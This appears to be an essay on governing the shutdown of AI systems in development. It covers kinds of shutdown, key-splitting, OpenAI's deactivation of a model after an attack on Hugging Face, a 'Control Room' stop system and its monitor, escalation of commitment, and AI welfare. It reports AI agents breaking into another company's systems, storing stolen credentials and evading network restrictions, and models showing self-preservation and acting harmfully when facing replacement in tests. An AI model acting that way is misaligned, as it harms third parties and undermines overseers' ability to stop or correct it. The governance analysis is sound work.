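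Large companies might try to stay below the limit by dividing their spending among subsidiaries. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that courts already have ways to treat related companies as one, and that only a few firms would be big enough to try it. But if smaller firms could eventually build models that help people make biological weapons, a rule based on spending would miss them, and Ball and Ramakrishnan admit that they have no very good answer to this.

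Regulating companies also leaves open who approves a release. Ball and Ramakrishnan describe a range of possible duties without endorsing any of them. The lightest would only require a company to disclose its tests and any dangerous behaviour it found. Others would require it to appoint a chief risk officer who reports to the board, or to consult independent auditors before risky decisions. The strictest resemble the controls on nuclear power stations, which need an operating licence and undergo continuous inspection. A government could therefore license a laboratory to operate, inspect its work during training, and require separate approval only for decisions that could cause exceptional harm. This would take fewer reviews than approving every model, and the government could intervene before a model was finished.

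## Shutting down a system still in development

A government that inspects a laboratory's work during training, or the laboratory's own staff, will sometimes want to shut down an unfinished model. "Shutting down" can mean at least five different things. Some are reversible within an hour and one is permanent, so it makes little sense to give the same people authority over all five.

### Five kinds of shutdown

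The mildest option is to withhold release, as OpenAI did with GPT-6.1 Astra. Customers don't get the model, but employees can continue to train and test it. A laboratory can also pause training and restart later from a checkpoint, a copy of the weights saved partway through. It can end use, so that people who rely on the model lose access, although researchers may still run it. It can deactivate the model, so that nobody can run it, but keep the weights. Finally, it can delete the weights.

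| Kind of shutdown | What it takes to undo | What a mistake costs | Who could order it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Withholding release | A decision to release | Sales and time | One person |
| Pausing training | A restart from the last checkpoint | Time and some computing work | One person |
| Ending use | Restored access | Disruption for users, some of whom won't return | One person in an emergency, several for good |
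| Deactivating, with the weights kept | The weights, the key that decrypts them, and software that still runs the model | Months of research | Two people |
| Deleting the weights | Nothing can undo it; new training would produce a different model | The model and the evidence it contains | Several people, at least one from outside |

The last column is a proposal based on how much harm a mistake would do. In the earlier example, five people could each block a project and each had a 10% chance of wrongly doing so, so a good project was blocked 41% of the time. If blocking a project means pausing its training for a day, sound projects lose less than half a day on average, a small delay in exchange for letting any of the five stop a dangerous run. If it meant deleting the weights, the same rule would destroy 41% of sound models. Requiring three of the five to agree would cut that to 0.9%, as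 long as they judged independently.

One person should be able to stop a training run, but restarting it should require several people to agree. An unnecessary pause wastes time, which is less serious than the risk of releasing a dangerous model by wrongly restarting the run.

Deciding who may end a model's use is harder, because a shutdown can itself be dangerous. If a hospital's records system depends on a model, a single engineer who switches the model off at night could hurt patients. A laboratory could let one person suspend a model for a day and require others to confirm the decision within that time.

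A laboratory can enforce some of these rules by encrypting a deactivated model and dividing the key among five people so that any three can restore the model but two can't. Dividing the key this way also protects against accidents, because losing the only key would in effect delete the model. If each person has a 10% chance of losing their part of the key, the chance that fewer than three parts survive is 0.9%.

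Deletion is still sometimes the right choice, because thieves can steal stored weights, and a model that can break into well-protected systems would be valuable to them. But a laboratory that fears theft can usually deactivate the model first and take its time deciding whether to delete it.

### The model behind the attack on Hugging Face

OpenAI has deactivated the research model that did most of the damage in the attack on Hugging Face. The company hasn't published the model's name and calls it Internal Model 1. According to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026), the model was about the same size as GPT-5.6 Sol, and its training had encouraged persistence and collaboration between agents. Only a few employees used it, and OpenAI never planned to release it.

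A laboratory can't deactivate a model completely unless it knows where all the copies are running. OpenAI's shutdown took more than a week. On 20 July the company blocked the hacking test in which the attack had started. By 23 July staff reported that they had stopped all work with this family of models and locked down the weights. Two days later the company ended all training and use of the model and of others derived from it. On 28 July OpenAI (2026) announced that it had "deactivated, encrypted, and restricted it from research access". The next day it shut down another checkpoint from the same family, which it had only just identified.

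The weights appear to survive, so OpenAI has chosen the strongest form of shutdown that it can still undo. It moved the checkpoints to restricted storage, removed the copies that researchers had been using, and began changing the encryption keys. A month after the attack, OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) described the weights as quarantined.

OpenAI had good evidence that its agents were responsible for the break-in at Hugging Face. On 20 July its staff found Hugging Face passwords and access codes among files the agents had stored on another company's service. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of them after the break-in, and its investigators had found the name of one of OpenAI's servers. This evidence justified stopping the model at once. OpenAI hasn't explained how it then chose between deactivating, retraining and deleting the model.

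OpenAI also hasn't said who decided to deactivate the model. According to the technical report, the teams that responded to the attack reported regularly to executive leadership, and the company's safety governance bodies reviewed the investigation and the repairs. That account doesn't establish whether a security manager, Altman or somebody else ordered the deactivation, or whether the Safety and Security Committee agreed beforehand or heard about it later. The public doesn't know how long OpenAI will keep the weights, who holds the keys, or whether researchers could get the model back.

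GPT-5.6 Sol took part in the attack too, but OpenAI continued to sell it. One reason to treat the two models differently is that Sol did much less of the damage. Another is that the version customers use has safeguards that OpenAI had removed for the test. But deactivating Sol would have cost the company a lot of revenue, whereas the research model had no customers. The deactivation shows that OpenAI will give up a dangerous model when it would lose little revenue by doing so, though it is weaker evidence of what the company would do with a dangerous product.

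### Who may order a stop

ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Develops AI Kill Switch For Rogue Models* (2026) describes how the Control Room, which OpenAI introduced in November 2026, stops a research job within 35 seconds. A job, such as a training run or a test, registers with the Control Room and receives an identifier linked to an approved safety case. Whenever the job asks a model for output, the software that runs the model checks whether the job still has permission. After a stop order, the software blocks these requests, though the job's own code may keep running.

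This design doesn't rely on the job to respond to a stop command, which matters if the agents inside it have learned to tamper with the software around them. The 35-second delay occurs because the system stores recent permissions for a short time to avoid checking every request again. OpenAI is trying to reduce the delay to zero.

But the delay before anyone gives the order can be much longer. When a model in training reached an outside chatbot on 20 September, OpenAI's monitoring raised an alert and a human reviewer acknowledged it. The run was supposed to stop automatically but didn't, and staff shut it down by hand about two and a half hours later. NDTV's *OpenAI Builds A 'Kill Switch' To Stop Risky AI Model Work* quotes the company as saying that the failure led to "confusion around whether it should have been stopped". A faster switch would have helped only after someone was sure the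 run should be stopped.

OpenAI already knew about this weakness. In August it promised clearer rules about who can stop a run or approve a restart, and the technical report listed the authority to pause, end or restore work as something OpenAI still had to clarify. The confusion in September came less than four weeks later. After the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI had examined its paused research jobs one at a time before letting each resume. That is a sensible way to restart, but OpenAI didn't say who approved each one.

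A stop order can come from a person or from a monitoring system. The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель* explains that the monitor is an AI model that watches the model in training. Such a monitor will raise many false alarms if dangerous jobs are rare. Suppose it checks 10,000 jobs a day, one of which is dangerous, and wrongly stops 1 in 1,000 of the harmless ones. It will stop about ten harmless jobs for every dangerous one. That is tolerable if a person can restart a harmless job in an hour, but letting the monitor delete weights at that error rate would be absurd.

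Nobody outside OpenAI can yet tell how well this works. CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research* notes that the company hasn't published how often it has used the system to stop jobs, how many of those stops followed false alarms, or any independent test results. The number of false alarms matters for safety as well as cost, because staff may hesitate to stop a run if they learn that most earlier stops were unnecessary.

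Legislators, too, have so far concentrated on how to stop a system. Two days after OpenAI disclosed its part in the attack, members of Congress Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran proposed the AI Kill Switch Act, which would require companies that build the most powerful systems to have a working way to halt them. IT Brew's *Why an AI 'kill switch' is complicated* asks who could shut down a model that is built into another company's software. The supplier may know that the model is dangerous, while the customer knows what will break if it stops.

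### Why people stop their own projects late

Psychologists have found that people who choose a project often put more into it when it goes badly, a pattern they call escalation of commitment. The people who started a project may therefore be reluctant to end it, even though they know it best.

Barry Staw tested this in *Knee-Deep in the Big Muddy* (1976). He asked 240 business students to play an executive dividing research money between two parts of a company. Half of them first chose which part should get $10 million. The other half were told that a previous executive had made that choice. Staw then told some students that the chosen part had since done well and others that it had done badly, and asked them all to divide another $20 million between the two parts.

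| | The chosen part did badly | The chosen part did well |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The student had chosen it | $13.07 million | $9.18 million |
| Someone else had chosen it | $9.43 million | $8.35 million |

The figures are the average amounts that students gave to the part chosen earlier. Students whose own choice had failed were the only group to give it more than half of the new money, averaging $3.64 million more than students who had inherited the same failure. The difference suggests that the students who had made the choice were trying to justify it.

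However, the students had no real money or career at stake, and giving more money to a struggling division is sometimes sensible. Other researchers have also had trouble repeating the result. In *Escalation Bias* (1993), the marketing researcher J. Scott Armstrong and two colleagues ran seven comparisons with 365 people, including three direct repetitions of Staw's study, and found little evidence of the effect.

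A later meta-analysis, *Cleaning Up the Big Muddy* (Sleesman, Conlon, McNamara and Miles, 2012), combined more than thirty years of research. It supported Staw's main claim that people persist more when they were responsible for the original decision, and found that they also persist more when they have already invested more. This is better evidence than any one experiment, but many of the studies asked people to imagine a decision, as Staw had. Combining studies doesn't remove a weakness they share.

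The research therefore gives some reason to distrust the people who started a model when they say it needs only a little more training. It doesn't show how large this bias is at AI laboratories, where the higher stakes could make people either more careful or more attached to the project. The research is also mostly about projects that lose money. A dangerous model may be a technical and commercial success, which would give its team a reason to continue even if nobody is trying to justify an old decision.

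### Rules, newcomers and money in stages

In *Pulling the Plug to Stop the New Product Drain*, William Boulding, Ruskin Morgan and Richard Staelin (1997) studied possible remedies by asking managers whether to keep a new product on the market after a bad launch. Many managers stayed committed to the failing product. Commitment was lower when they had agreed in advance on a rule for when to stop, or when someone new made the later decision. The managers were more experienced than Staw's students, but this was still an exercise, and no colleagues would lose their jobs if the product ended.

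A stopping rule is useful because people write it before they know who will be disappointed by it. A rule for a training run might require stopping the run if the model gets around a network restriction even once, whatever the team thinks the reason was. Such a rule would have settled the question that confused OpenAI's staff in September. But stopping rules can only cover dangers that somebody has imagined, and few people would have written one about agents leaving one another notes in a software store.

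The rule must also prevent the people it binds from reopening the decision. Biogen, for example, stopped its trials of aducanumab, then reanalysed the data and found grounds to apply for approval. A second look is sometimes right, but if the team that wants a project to continue can always ask for another analysis, it will eventually find a favourable one.

Evidence from real organisations supports bringing in a new decision-maker. *Escalation at the Credit Window* (Staw, Barsade and Koput, 1997) followed 132 Californian banks for nine years. When a bank's senior managers left, it tended to set aside more money for bad loans and to write more of them off. Changes on the board of directors had no such effect. This fits the idea that the departing managers had been protecting their own decisions. But new managers also have a selfish reason to admit losses early, since their predecessors will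 get the blame. A new head of research might end a sound project for the same reason.

A third remedy is to release money in stages, with a decision before each one. An AI laboratory could release computing time instead. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argues that a laboratory should be required to produce structured safety documentation before it continues any large reinforcement learning run. The Control Room partly enforces this, because a job in which agents use a model needs an approved safety case to run. A team would then need permission to continue a run that would normally continue until someone objected.

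Reviewing a project in stages works less well as the project nears completion. Suppose a model will cost $100 million in four equal payments and bring in only $40 million. No laboratory that knew this at the outset would start. But a laboratory that learns it just before the last payment can reasonably spend another $25 million to gain $40 million, even though the project as a whole loses money. So a late financial review, even an unbiased one, will often approve a project that an early one would have stopped.

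The danger to the public doesn't shrink as the remaining cost of development falls. If the finished model has a 5% chance of causing serious harm, that chance is the same whether the laboratory has spent a quarter of the money or nearly all of it. A laboratory should therefore keep the safety decision at each stage separate from the financial one, or the small remaining cost will make a dangerous model seem worth finishing.

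### Good projects stopped too early

The early history of statins, which lower cholesterol, gives one reason for caution about taking decisions away from a project's founders. In 1980 the Japanese company Sankyo abandoned the first statin, compactin, after dogs given very large doses appeared to develop cancer. The American company Merck, which was testing a similar drug called lovastatin, suspended its trials when it heard about the problem. Akira Endo, who had discovered compactin, later argued that people had misread the results and that the dogs didn't have cancer.

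Merck did more safety tests and resumed its trials, and American regulators approved lovastatin in 1987. In 1994 a trial of 4,444 people with heart disease found that a related drug, simvastatin, reduced deaths by 30%. If everyone had treated the first safety concern as final, many people would have died unnecessarily.

Merck's suspension was still reasonable, since nobody should give healthy-looking patients a drug that may cause cancer while the question is open. Merck then differed from the other company by keeping the drug and looking for better evidence. Its example is a strong argument for letting a cautious outsider pause an AI laboratory's project, and for requiring more evidence, including the founders' own, before anyone destroys it.

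A newcomer will probably stop more sound projects than a founder would. Suppose that a laboratory has 100 projects, of which 20 are dangerous. The founders would continue 10 of the dangerous projects and stop 4 of the 80 sound ones. A newcomer would continue only 4 dangerous projects but stop 16 sound ones. Replacing the founders would therefore stop 6 more dangerous projects and 12 more sound ones. This is worthwhile if continuing a dangerous project does more than twice as much harm as stopping a sound one. That is likely if the model could attack other companies, but less likely if the only risk is that it writes slightly worse summaries.

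Nobody knows how many stopped projects would have succeeded and how many would have ended in disaster, because they were never finished. People remember statins because Merck revived them after stopping their development.

### Whether the model has interests of its own

So far, the harm from shutdowns has fallen on companies, customers and the public, but some philosophers think a shutdown may one day harm the AI system too. *Taking AI Welfare Seriously* (Long, Sebo and colleagues, 2024) argues that there is a realistic possibility that some AI systems will soon have moral status, meaning that their interests matter for their own sake. A system might have moral status because it is conscious, or because it is a robust agent, with goals of its own that it can reflect on and pursue.

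Long, Sebo and colleagues argue that if there is a real chance that a being can be harmed, people should take reasonable precautions before they are sure, as many already do with animals whose capacity for pain is in doubt. They don't claim that any present system can be harmed, but they ask AI companies to acknowledge the question, assess their systems for signs of consciousness and agency, and prepare policies. They also warn against spending resources or giving up control for the sake of systems that feel nothing.

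How much precaution is reasonable depends on its cost. A two-terabyte model would cost roughly $40 a month to store at ordinary cloud prices, though guarding it properly would cost much more. Keeping an old model available to everyone is far more expensive, because it takes up computers that could run a newer model. Even a small chance that deletion harms someone could justify paying to store a model without justifying the expense of keeping it available.

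In *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (November 2025), Anthropic promised, as a precaution, to keep the weights of every model it has released, and of later models in significant internal use, for at least as long as the company exists. It also promised to interview each model before retiring it and record its responses about its development and any preferences it has about future models, but did not promise to act on those preferences. In a trial interview, Claude Sonnet 3.6 was mostly neutral about its retirement, but asked the company to make the interviews standard and give more support to users attached to a particular model.

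These commitments cover little of what happens during development. OpenAI's deactivated model was never released and only a few researchers used it, so the commitments probably wouldn't have covered it if Anthropic had built it. They also leave out the many checkpoints that a laboratory discards during an ordinary training run. If moral status depends on what a system is like, whether a company released it is irrelevant. Anthropic's limit makes more sense on practical grounds, because people have come to rely on the models it has released.

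The main objection is that concern for AI systems could make people hesitate when they urgently need to shut one down. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI, told The Guardian in December 2025 that models already show signs of self-preservation in experiments, and that giving them rights would eventually mean not being allowed to shut them down. Letting a model's objections count also carries another risk. If models that plead for survival stay in use longer, a laboratory may end up selecting for that behavior.

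This objection is strong against any rule that gives the model a say before a pause, but much weaker against keeping the weights, because people have less reason to hesitate over stopping a model they know can be restored. Anthropic also hopes that its commitment to keep weights will reduce the risk that a model resists replacement, since some Claude models acted harmfully when they faced replacement in tests with invented scenarios. Experiments could test whether a promise of storage changes a model's behaviour. In an emergency, the model should be stopped first and interviewed later, on an isolated computer, if there is any reason to.

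It is harder to say who could speak for the system. The laboratory has a conflict of interest, because it trained the model, wants to replace it and chooses the interview questions. The model's own words are doubtful evidence, since training shapes what it says about itself. A laboratory that wanted calm interviews could train the model to give them. A model also runs as many copies, which may not agree, so an interview with one copy could miss the disagreement. OpenAI found that some agents joined in the attack on Hugging Face while others refused, one of which reasoned that the activity was "clearly unethical".

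Courts appoint guardians to represent children and others who can't represent themselves. A laboratory could similarly appoint an outsider to represent a model. This person would interview many copies of it, look for signs of interests in its behaviour as well as its words, and give their view before the laboratory decides whether to delete it. They should have no power to delay a pause or a deactivation. Until there is better evidence that models have interests, the right to give a view is probably enough, because a veto over deletion could force a laboratory to keep a model even if thieves were likely to steal it.

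### What deletion destroys

Keeping the weights also makes sense for people who think a model has no interests, because investigators may need the model after an accident. Records of what it did are enough to answer some questions. For example, OpenAI could work out from its records that 93% of the tasks the agents discussed on their message board had never been solved by any of its models, which helps explain why the agents looked for answers elsewhere. But investigators have to run the model again to find out what it would have done if one of the safeguards had been on.

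OpenAI did take some care with evidence. When its staff took the damaged software store offline on 5 July, they preserved its contents before building a new one, and the company's later timeline includes the agents' messages from before the rebuild. The model's weights are more important as evidence because California's lawsuit alleges that the attack was foreseeable. An expert testing the model might find that it attacks other systems readily, or only under very unusual conditions, so the results could help either side.

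The people whose decisions led to an accident shouldn't be able to delete the model that caused it. An executive might sincerely want to remove a dangerous system and also be glad that doing so destroys evidence. Before the laboratory destroys anything, outside investigators could confirm in writing that they have finished, and a court could do the same if there is a lawsuit. Until then, the laboratory would have to guard the weights, and somebody outside the team that built the model should hold part of the key.
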